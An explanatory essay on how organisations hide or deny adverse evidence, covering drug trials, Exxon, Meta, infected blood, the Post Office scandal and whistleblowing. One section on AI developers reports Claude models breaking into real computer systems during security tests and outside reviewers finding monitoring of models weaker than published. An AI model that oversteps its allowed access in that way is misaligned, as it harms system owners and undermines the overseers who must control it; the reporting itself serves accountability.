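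The drugs also worked better than placebo in the FDA's figures, but by less than the journal articles implied. The 2008 comparison could not establish who was responsible for the difference. Some companies may have chosen not to write up their negative trials, and some journals may have rejected papers that reported them. Rejection by journals is a poor explanation for articles that presented a negative trial as positive, although authors who expect rejection have a reason to write that way.

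Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive and 15 negative. All the positive trials were published in agreement with the FDA's assessment, as were seven (47%) of the negative ones, compared with 11% of the negative trials for the older drugs. The journal articles overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations (0.29 against the FDA's 0.24), about half as much as for the older drugs.

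The drugs varied widely around this average. In Turner and colleagues' list of trials, all five negative trials of the two drugs approved in 2013, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, were published in a form consistent with the FDA's view. Vilazodone, approved in 2011, had two positive trials and five negative ones, and its makers published only the positive ones.

### Making companies announce their trials

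Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not on a public register before they began. A 2007 US law then made companies report the results of many trials on the register. The first rule is roughly the remedy that Dye's model implies, because it lets outsiders know that evidence will exist before anyone knows what it is.

The trials in the newer antidepressant study fit this idea well. Of the 30 trials, 22 had a registration number, and all 22 were published, though one article made two negative trials look positive. Six of the eight trials without a number were not published. But five of those six were trials of vilazodone, so the pattern might reflect that drug's history more than the effect of registration. Unregistered trials are also likely to be older, and attitudes to publication were changing anyway.

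Registration also makes researchers commit to a main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand. Existing treatments may also have become harder to improve on, which would lower the success rate even if researchers were no more honest than before.

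Compliance with the reporting law has been patchy. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had been reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% at any time. The FDA had the power to fine sponsors that did not comply but had not used it. Because the trials were listed, though, DeVito and his colleagues could at least count those with missing results.

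### Exxon's climate forecasts

The oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since 1999) began studying the greenhouse effect seriously in the late 1970s. A 1982 primer for its managers described the warming that scientists expected from fossil fuels. A covering letter asked that the document stay within the company.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compares the temperature forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. They predicted an average warming of about 0.20°C per decade. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no warming, they scored 72% on average, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

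In public the company sounded much less certain. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 paper by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong. It cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge, after a trial, praised the diligence of its staff and rejected the state's claim that the company had misled investors. That case was about how the company had accounted for the cost of future climate regulation, and the judge said he was not absolving it of responsibility for climate change. The ruling is therefore not evidence against the comparison of forecasts with advertisements.

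A better defence is that Exxon kept little of the science secret. Its researchers published dozens of papers in academic journals, and their forecasts agreed with those of universities and governments, so anyone looking for the information could have found it. An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that managers in 1985 knew it would be accurate. But these points do not explain why the company told different audiences different things. In an earlier study, from 2017, Supran and Oreskes found that 83% of the company's scientific papers and 80% of its internal documents accepted that people were warming the planet. Only 12% of its paid newspaper columns did so, and 81% expressed doubt. Published adverse evidence can therefore have little effect if sponsors or customers read newspapers rather than academic journals.

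### Meta's research on its users

In a brief that became public in November 2025, American school districts suing Meta, which owns Facebook, described a 2020 research project called Mercury. Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen had asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the brief, Meta then ended the work and told staff that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the findings. One researcher disagreed internally and said the study did show a causal effect. Another compared silence about the results to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes.

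The brief also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. If so, this fits Dye's model, in which an organisation benefits because outsiders can't tell whether it has evidence.

Meta says it stopped the project because the study was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would feel better after giving it up. This objection is reasonable, because participants know they have stopped using Facebook, but it would usually be a reason to design a better study. However, the lawyers who wrote the brief picked the most damaging passages from a large number of documents.

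In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect certain documents. She found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta called these routine legal discussions and said nobody had destroyed any findings. A ruling on privilege is only a preliminary judgement of the evidence, but this one suggests that companies may hold back findings because they could be used against them in court, a motive that the simple disclosure models leave out.

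Another unpublished study came up at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. Meta and the University of Chicago had surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents for a project called MYST. They found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. The finding was awkward for Meta, which promotes parental controls as a safeguard. Meta's lawyers replied that the survey asked whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted.

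Meta has also helped to publish unwelcome results. Before the 2020 US election it worked with outside academics on experiments in which about 35,000 people stopped using Facebook or Instagram, most of them for a week and the others for six weeks. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that the longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are small. The Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Meta had agreed beforehand that the academics would have the final say over what they published, so it could not withhold the results once they were known.

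### What AI developers show to outside reviewers

Companies that build advanced AI hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their systems are, and some now let outsiders see part of what they don't publish. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. One section argued that misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

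METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version of that section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

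After reading the examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their overall conclusion stayed the same, so the public version had not misled readers about the level of risk, but it had given them too favourable a view of the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. But they worked only from the internal report, so they couldn't look for evidence missing from it.

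METR had wider access for its next study, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but this time the company removed much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk giving others a roadmap.

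This is the kind of cost that Verrecchia had in mind, and it may well be the true reason. But a reader who sees only the redacted page can't tell whether the redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassment. METR's contract helped somewhat by letting METR reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The redactions also didn't keep every unwelcome conclusion out of print. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

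Anthropic has also published adverse evidence about itself. The August report disclosed that filters meant to stop the company's models from helping people make biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by outside contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and included a review of the report by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the review described the report as mostly candid but criticised it for making one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and for omitting the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair, but readers did not learn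 what the incident was.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal things that nobody inside knew. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while compiling records for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious, and in September it published an account of all four incidents.

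## How public bodies deny failure and silence those who report it

Withholding bad results works best while nobody outside the organisation knows anything has gone wrong. Once people have died, officials have to say something, and their successors tend to stick to that first statement. In Britain, critics call it *institutional defensiveness* when public bodies protect their reputation by denying or minimising failure.

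Suppose one of the inspectorate's thirty-seven unreported bridges collapses and kills six people. A press officer needs a statement by four o'clock, so she says that the inspectors followed the best practice of the time, without knowing whether this is true. When the families write a year later, a new director copies her sentence into his reply. The minister refuses them an inquiry because the director has assured him there is nothing to find. Meanwhile, a clerk throws out the old survey files, and an inspector who says she warned about the bridge is moved to a desk job.

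### Why denial gets harder to give up

Suppose that admitting the failure would cost the director *A*, counting money, blame and embarrassment. If she repeats the denial instead, there is a probability *q* that the truth comes out during her time in office anyway. She then pays *A* plus a penalty *d* for having repeated it. Otherwise she pays nothing and leaves the problem to her successor. Denial is cheaper for her whenever *q*(*A* + *d*) is less than *A*, or

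*q* < *A* / (*A* + *d*)

Suppose admitting a failure does 10 units of damage (*A*), and being caught denying it adds another 10 (*d*). Denial is then less damaging on average only if the chance of exposure is below 50%. Each repeated denial increases *A*, because whoever eventually admits the failure must also explain the years of denial. The penalty *d* need not grow, since a new director can say she relied on her officials. If *A* rises to 40 while *d* stays at 10, denial is less damaging at any chance of exposure below 80%. A director who puts the chance at 60% would therefore admit the failure in the first year, when *A* is 10, but deny it in the tenth if *A* has reached 40 by then.

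Refusing an inquiry, losing files and sidelining the inspector all reduce *q* for a while, but they also add to *A* because they will look like a cover-up whatever the reason for them. The sketch leaves out conscience and doesn't describe people who sincerely believe the denial.

### Infected blood

In the 1970s and 1980s the National Health Service (NHS) treated people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, with concentrates made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. Some of the plasma came from paid donors and prisoners in the United States. The concentrates and blood transfusions infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis. About 3,000 of them had died by the time Sir Brian Langstaff, a former High Court judge, published the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024).

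Civil servants call an agreed form of words a "line to take". In June 1989, while patients with HIV were suing the government, an official told ministers that the government had acted as quickly as the best expert opinion allowed. That November the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told MPs that the patients had received the best treatment available on the medical advice of the time. Langstaff could not establish what facts, if any, supported this claim, and he found no such advice from the Chief Medical Officer. The line left out the alternatives to concentrates, the use of prison blood and whether doctors had told patients about the risks.

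By January 1995 ministers were applying the claim to people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, a different group who had received different treatment. Their counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland copied it into letters, and it remained in use for about twenty years. John Horam, a health minister in the 1990s, testified that he had assumed officials had checked it.

Another official line was that Britain could not have begun screening blood for hepatitis C before 1991. Japan had used a test since 1989, and the United States, Australia and most European countries since 1990. In 2001 the High Court found that Britain should have acted sooner. Officials were still giving ministers this line in 2009, months after an independent inquiry under Lord Archer had again set out the dates.

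The government's defence also began to influence decisions about patients. In January 1995 Scotland wanted to quickly trace people who might have been infected through transfusions. Tom Sackville, a health minister in London, urged it to wait for the rest of the country, partly because acting separately would "seriously compromise the Government's defence" that it had moved as fast as possible.

Meanwhile, important Department of Health files had disappeared. In 1993 someone in the department marked the files of its advisory committee on blood safety for destruction, and staff destroyed them over the next five years. The Infected Blood Inquiry tentatively concluded that this person had probably acted because of what the files contained. Internal auditors did not interview several of the main witnesses for their 2000 audit. But the inquiry's chair, Brian Langstaff, thought a high-level conspiracy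 to destroy documents highly unlikely, and he found innocent explanations for some of the other losses. The department had probably destroyed the missing papers of David Owen, a health minister in the 1970s, because staff thought that was the correct procedure, though Owen had long suspected a worse reason.

Without a clear record, even a sceptical minister had trouble finding out what had happened. In 2002 Yvette Cooper, then a junior health minister, doubted what officials were telling her and ordered a review of the surviving papers. She soon left the department, which rewrote the draft review and published it in 2006. The final version did not mention that the department had understood by 1980 that the disease later called hepatitis C was serious. Langstaff found that the rewriting was plainly intentional, but he attributed it more to strong and honest beliefs about the past than to a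 wish to hide embarrassing material.

The Haemophilia Society, which represents patients, called for a public inquiry in 1998. Ministers replied over the years that the facts were already public, although their department knew that documents were missing. The refusals continued despite changes of government in 1997 and 2010. Each new government could have blamed the last one, but would have had to pay compensation from its own budget. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, testified that he, the prime minister's office and the Treasury did not want an inquiry because they knew it might recommend large payments. Theresa May's government gave way in July 2017, days after the leaders of six opposition parties, including the party whose votes kept her in office, demanded an inquiry.

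Langstaff concluded that there had been a cover-up, though not an orchestrated plot by a handful of people. He called it "more subtle, more pervasive and more chilling in its implications". His evidence supports two of the causes set out at the start, self-interest and sincere belief. Fear of paying compensation explains why the department resisted an inquiry, but not why ministers who had no part in the original decisions repeated the lines so confidently. Most of them seem to have believed what they read out.

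The same department acted differently in the 1990s, when variant CJD, a fatal brain disease linked to infected beef, threatened the blood supply. The department took precautions before anyone knew of a case transmitted through blood. Langstaff thought a wish to avoid past mistakes may have played a part, but he found no direct evidence that it did.

### The Post Office prosecutions

Postmasters run local post offices under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for money missing from their accounts. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the computer company Fujitsu. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, finds that some Fujitsu staff knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Some senior Post Office employees also knew this, or should have. Yet the Post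 Office maintained what Williams calls the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate.

Postmasters complained about Horizon almost from the start. Complaining was risky because the Post Office could use a reported shortfall as evidence against the postmaster who reported it. Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Bridlington, repeatedly rang the helpline about losses of around £25,000. The Post Office sued him and won in 2007, and a costs order of £321,000 bankrupted him. The Post Office's solicitor had recorded that the aim was more to defend Horizon and send other postmasters a message than to recover the money.

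About 1,000 people were convicted in the scandal, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and Williams considers it a real possibility that 13 suicides were connected with Horizon. Each conviction made it harder to admit a fault in the software, because doing so would have cast doubt on all the earlier cases.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had not disclosed faults he knew about in the Horizon computer system. Weeks later Clarke wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of calls about Horizon's problems. The Post Office stopped prosecuting that autumn but still denied that the system was at fault. It fought 555 claimants in the High Court until 2019, when the judge accepted their main arguments.

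Redress schemes had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Much of this would not have been needed if the Post Office had admitted the faults in 2000. The Post Office has paid one law firm £86 million for work on the public inquiry, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

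It is not yet fully established who knew what, and when. Williams has reserved the supporting evidence for later volumes, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry cannot publish until the people he criticises have had a chance to respond. In July 2026 he said the rest was still some months away. Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution.

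### Arranging not to know

In *The Unknowers* (2019), the sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term *strategic ignorance* for creating or exploiting gaps in knowledge to avoid liability for earlier actions. In the simplest cases, people avoid learning something by not commissioning a study or not asking a question.

The Post Office came close to writing down its reasons for denying Horizon's faults. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior manager, wrote an internal report that defended the system and advised against an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court. If it appeared to doubt its own system, he wrote, it would have to halt all its prosecutions, and the courts might reopen past convictions.

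Ismay considered an investigation of Horizon but argued against it because of what would follow if the Post Office were seen to have doubts. He was not necessarily lying, since he may well have believed that Horizon was sound. By contrast, a hospital doctor lied to Lesley McEvoy in 1985, persuading her to accept a transfusion by showing her bags of blood labelled "heat treated". Nobody can heat-treat whole blood, and the transfusion gave her hepatitis C. Ismay also made a deliberate choice, whereas the Department of Health was probably just negligent when a clear-out destroyed a retired official's copies of the missing blood files. A useful test is whether managers would have ordered the review if they had been sure that no court would ever see it.

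A question that nobody asked is harder to classify. Stephen Dorrell, health secretary from 1995 to 1997, told the Infected Blood Inquiry that ministers and officials could have asked whether there was evidence of negligent care in the hepatitis C cases, and that apparently nobody did. No memo records why. Dorrell thought the patients' groups would have pressed the point if there had been a case. The Haemophilia Society had said that its campaign did not rest on negligence.

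For Dorrell himself, this looks more like a lack of curiosity, since his officials had given him a confident briefing. The department has less excuse, because it was telling ministers, without checking, that there had been no negligence, while it resisted payments that would have been much harder to refuse if there had been. Still, people can avoid a question for years without deciding to, so the documents may never show whether the avoidance was deliberate.

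Strategic ignorance is also hard to punish, because it leaves no false statement or hidden report to find. It has the same effect as the inspectorate could achieve by doing fewer surveys, except that here people have already been harmed.

### What happens to people who speak up

A *whistleblower* is a member of an organisation who reports its wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. Pressure to keep quiet can come from colleagues as well as superiors. Early in the AIDS epidemic, a senior blood specialist in Cardiff, almost certainly Professor Allan Jacobs, told the journalist Susan Douglas that he feared blood products might transmit the disease. He begged her not to name him, because he could predict how his colleagues would react. When she reported the danger in *The Mail on Sunday* in May 1983, other specialists attacked the article, and one complained to the Press Council,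 which called the article alarmist.

Estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation vary widely. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases where a named employee had exposed the fraud, that person said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 Australian public servants for a 2008 study, and only about 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. In a 2010 survey of American federal employees, about a third of the whistleblowers whose identity had become known said the same.

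Much of the difference probably arises because Dyck and his colleagues studied scandals that became public, while the surveys included many reports that a manager quietly dealt with. Retaliation therefore seems far from universal but much more likely when the accusation threatens the whole organisation. All these figures rely on whistleblowers' accounts of their own treatment and leave out people who were too frightened to report anything.

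People appear to report more problems when they risk less by doing so. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that American workers made more complaints about workplace safety when their state raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less of a hardship. Legal protection is less reassuring if it only lets people sue after their employer has retaliated. Britain has had such a law since 1998, and since 2016 NHS organisations in England have also appointed "freedom to speak up" guardians to help staff raise concerns. In the 2023 NHS staff survey, about 62% said they felt safe to speak up about anything that worried them, and only about half were confident that their employer would deal with it.

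Rewards may have a larger effect. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in that industry but only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. In experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) found that offering a reward could reduce reporting, apparently because people who would have acted from duty began to think about the money.

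Rewards of this kind also depend on recovering money. A doctor who warned about infected plasma in 1983 would have saved lives, but the Treasury would have recovered no money from which to pay a reward.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

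Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should never have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it but should have. Piper then published company papers that gave OpenAI similar powers and bore Altman's signature, though this does not prove that he had read them. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it. It also told former staff that they could keep their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

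OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is only a partial defence, because a threat can work without being carried out. In July 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements had discouraged staff from going to the authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, but much of what worries AI staff may be dangerous without being illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A California law in force since January 2026 partly addresses this gap. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to their managers,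 and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It covers only employees whose job involves managing such risks, so an engineer in another team, or a contractor, would have to rely on more general laws. From August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to extend whistleblower protection to AI staff throughout the United States.

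### A legal duty to be candid

Whistleblower protection relies on individuals to come forward, whereas a *duty of candour* requires the organisation to disclose failures without being asked. NHS trusts in England have had this duty since 2014, following an inquiry into very poor care at Stafford Hospital. When treatment goes wrong and causes serious harm, the trust must tell the patient or family, apologise and give a written account.

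Enforcement has been light. The regulator first prosecuted a trust for breaking the duty in 2020, when University Hospitals Plymouth admitted that it had not been open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after a procedure. The court fined it £1,600 and ordered it to pay costs of nearly £11,000. In a government review published in 2024, only a minority of respondents thought health care providers complied with the duty properly, although people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Langstaff complained that officials had not audited whether efforts to improve candour worked. Nobody can say how often trusts comply, because there is no reliable count of the incidents that should have led to a disclosure.

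Hospitals that admit errors may face fewer lawsuits than they fear. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation without waiting to be sued. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 for every 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the policy may explain only some of the drop, but there was no sign of a surge in lawsuits.

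The "Hillsborough Law", formally the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, would extend the duty to officials throughout the British state. It is named after the Sheffield football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police blamed drunken fans, and the families did not obtain a verdict of unlawful killing until 2016. The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously in July 2026, according to Associated Press' *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (2026). A dispute over the intelligence services had delayed the bill, which now covers them but lets them disclose sensitive material through a secure process. The bill still needed approval from the House of Lords, and it had not become law by 29 October, when PoliticsHome published the opinion article *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026).

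Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that officials would have to be candid with inquiries and investigations or face criminal liability. The duty could also cover private contractors, and the government's notes give the example of a supplier whose faulty software harms the public, as Fujitsu's did. Bereaved families would get legal aid, whatever their income, at inquests involving a public body.

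These provisions would have made it riskier for the Post Office to withhold what it knew about Horizon. They would have done less for infected patients between 1998 and 2017, because a duty to be candid with an inquiry does not require ministers to hold one. The bill would also make it an offence to mislead the public, and as introduced, the offence covered recklessness as well as intent. Under that version, prosecutors might have had a case against an official who drafted the "best treatment" line without checking it, but probably not against the ministers who trusted him.

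## How organisations take on new missions when the old one ends

Officials who hide or deny failure are defending a mission the organisation still has. An organisation can also lose its mission, because it succeeds or because events make the work pointless. Its leaders must then close it or find it a new one.

*Goal succession* is the adoption of a new mission after the old one is achieved or becomes irrelevant. The American sociologist Peter Blau described it in a 1955 study of two government agencies. According to *Voluntary Associations*, a late-1960s encyclopaedia entry by Banton and Sills, Blau found that officials looked for new goals once old routines had served their purpose, partly to motivate staff and partly to justify the agency's existence. They did not necessarily cling to those routines, as Merton's rule-bound clerks might have done.

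Suppose a country replaces all its bridges with a design that never needs inspecting. The bridge inspectorate still has 400 engineers, a laboratory and a good reputation. Its director looks for problems that her engineers could work on and no other agency handles, and chooses dams. She then asks parliament to change the law so that the inspectorate can cover them. Parliament has only one detailed proposal to consider, because nobody is employed to plan a new dam agency, and that proposal comes from people who would lose their jobs if the inspectorate closed.

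Taking on a new mission when the old one ends differs from the gradual growth that Downs expected of ageing bureaus, as when the inspectorate began to license builders while it still had bridges to inspect. The end of a mission gives a sponsor a reason to consider closure, which gradual growth seldom does. But if the inspectors had already been checking dams for ten years when the last old bridge came down, parliament might not notice that it had to decide whether to keep the inspectorate.

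Some organisations dissolve when their mission ends. The Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which campaigned against British rule in America, disbanded once the Revolution had achieved their aims.

### The March of Dimes

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. The foundation raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts, through an annual campaign called the March of Dimes. The money paid for research and for patients' hospital care. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, used the charity's archives to reconstruct what happened when the charity succeeded.

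Jonas Salk began developing a polio vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete. He invited Melvin Glasser, a child-welfare activist and administrator, to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future, and Glasser joined the staff in 1953. In early 1954 Gallup asked 2,000 Americans which other health problems mattered to them and how much they would support the foundation in tackling them. Researchers at Columbia University interviewed another 1,000 people and 234 leaders of local chapters. Gallup and the Columbia researchers both found strong support for the foundation and thought it could probably expand if it kept its volunteers and local chapters.

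Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new mission. The problem had to threaten people of every class and region, so that the foundation could keep collecting small gifts from millions of donors. He identified 16 areas that needed urgent attention. After the vaccine proved effective in April 1955, he cut these to a short list that included old age, mental health, arthritis and birth defects.

Glasser considered old age a huge public health concern, but O'Connor thought it would neither interest the chapters nor offer a clear path for research. The stigma of mental illness would have made fundraising hard, and volunteers would have had little to do. Arthritis and birth defects, like polio, disabled children and required similar rehabilitation. The medical director also thought a virus might cause arthritis, which would have suited the foundation's expertise.

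In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would become a "flexible force" against disease, beginning with arthritis, birth defects and what remained of polio. The new programme did not reverse the fall in donations, which had begun straight after the vaccine's success and continued until 1965. By 1959 the chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care, but he ended the policy in 1960, and many volunteers left.

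The foundation recovered after it narrowed its mission. It gave up arthritis in 1964 to concentrate on birth defects, and in 1965 donations rose for the first time in a decade. Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard test of a newborn's health, had been touring the country to explain birth defects to a public that knew little about them. But donations did not return to their 1954 peak of $64 million until the 1980s, and by then inflation had greatly reduced the value of that sum.

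The sociologist David Sills, who worked on the Columbia study, predicted in 1957 that the foundation would adjust successfully, arguing that its volunteers had already made it more than a polio charity. Ten years later he noted that it was still thriving. That is true if survival is the measure, but many of the volunteers had continued to think of it as the polio foundation.

Sills also compared four other associations, of which two adapted well. The American Red Cross added public health work and a blood donor programme when the world wars ended. The Young Men's Christian Association moved from evangelism towards sport and social activities, and admitted women and non-Protestants. The Townsend Organization had campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression, but prosperity and private pensions removed much of its purpose. As its membership collapsed, it offered recreation to the elderly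 and sold goods to keep itself going. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union kept its numbers but fell back on condemning middle-class drinkers. Sills warned that these cases were too few and too fragmentary to establish when associations adapt.

### The Bank for International Settlements

Governments founded the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations from the First World War. Germany stopped paying in 1931. According to *Are international organizations like the Bank for International Settlements unable to die?* (Bernholz, 2009), the bank's annual profit fell from 15.2 million gold francs in 1931–32 to 8.6 million in 1938–39. It cut its staff from 115 to 78 and reduced salaries twice. It also found new work, holding and exchanging gold for central banks and publishing financial statistics that the economist John Maynard Keynes admired.

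For central bankers, though, the main purpose of the Bank for International Settlements had not ended. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England, had wanted a private club for central banks since 1925, and reparations gave him and his colleagues an opportunity to create one. The new bank's founding documents let it promote international financial relations in general, made the central bank governors its directors, and gave the board wide powers to change its statutes.

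During the Second World War the bank depended on interest from its German investments, which supplied 70% of its revenue in 1940–41 and 82% towards the end. Germany paid partly in gold, some of it looted from occupied countries. Roger Auboin, the bank's general manager, later argued that the bank had no legal right to refuse the payments and had kept records so that investigators could trace the bars. Bernholz thinks the bank took the risk to survive, since it would otherwise have run out of money.

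In July 1944 the Allied governments met at Bretton Woods to plan the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The conference papers reproduced by CVCE (2003), a research centre on European integration, include a recommendation to liquidate the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) "at the earliest possible moment". Norway proposed the liquidation with strong American backing. Harry White of the US Treasury saw the bank as friendly to the Axis powers and a possible rival to the new institutions.

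But the conference could only recommend dissolving the bank. Dissolution required a three-quarters majority at the bank's own general meeting, and the United States was not a member. European central banks, led by the Bank of England, persuaded their finance ministries to put off a decision. A staff paper in the National Advisory Council's *Bank for International Settlements* shows that American officials were still discussing after the war what further steps, "if any", to take. In 1948 the bank agreed to return 3,740 kilograms of looted gold.

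Meanwhile the BIS had taken on new work. In November 1947 France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg chose it to keep track of what they owed one another each month, and in 1950 it became the agent for a wider European payments system. The bank's chiefs had already returned from Washington in May 1947 with the news that the Americans would no longer press for liquidation, so this work cannot be what first lifted the threat. The central banks probably kept the BIS alive long enough for it to become useful again. The BIS now serves central banks as they try to keep money and the financial system stable.

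Bernholz lists eleven conditions that help international bodies survive. They include broad founding tasks, an income of their own, tax-free salaries, and pleasant meetings and the chance of a well-paid job there later for the people who are supposed to supervise the body. He found all eleven at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). That makes the list plausible, but a single case that meets every condition cannot show which conditions mattered.

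### NATO after the Cold War

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) was founded in 1949 to defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. When the Soviet threat disappeared, several prominent scholars expected the alliance to break up. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, attributed NATO's survival to the kinds of assets it had built up, meaning its rules and procedures as well as its forces.

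An asset is *specific* if it works well for one purpose and poorly for others, and *general* if it is useful for many. A naval base in the Pacific is valuable only if the next danger is nearby, but an aircraft carrier can move to wherever the danger is.

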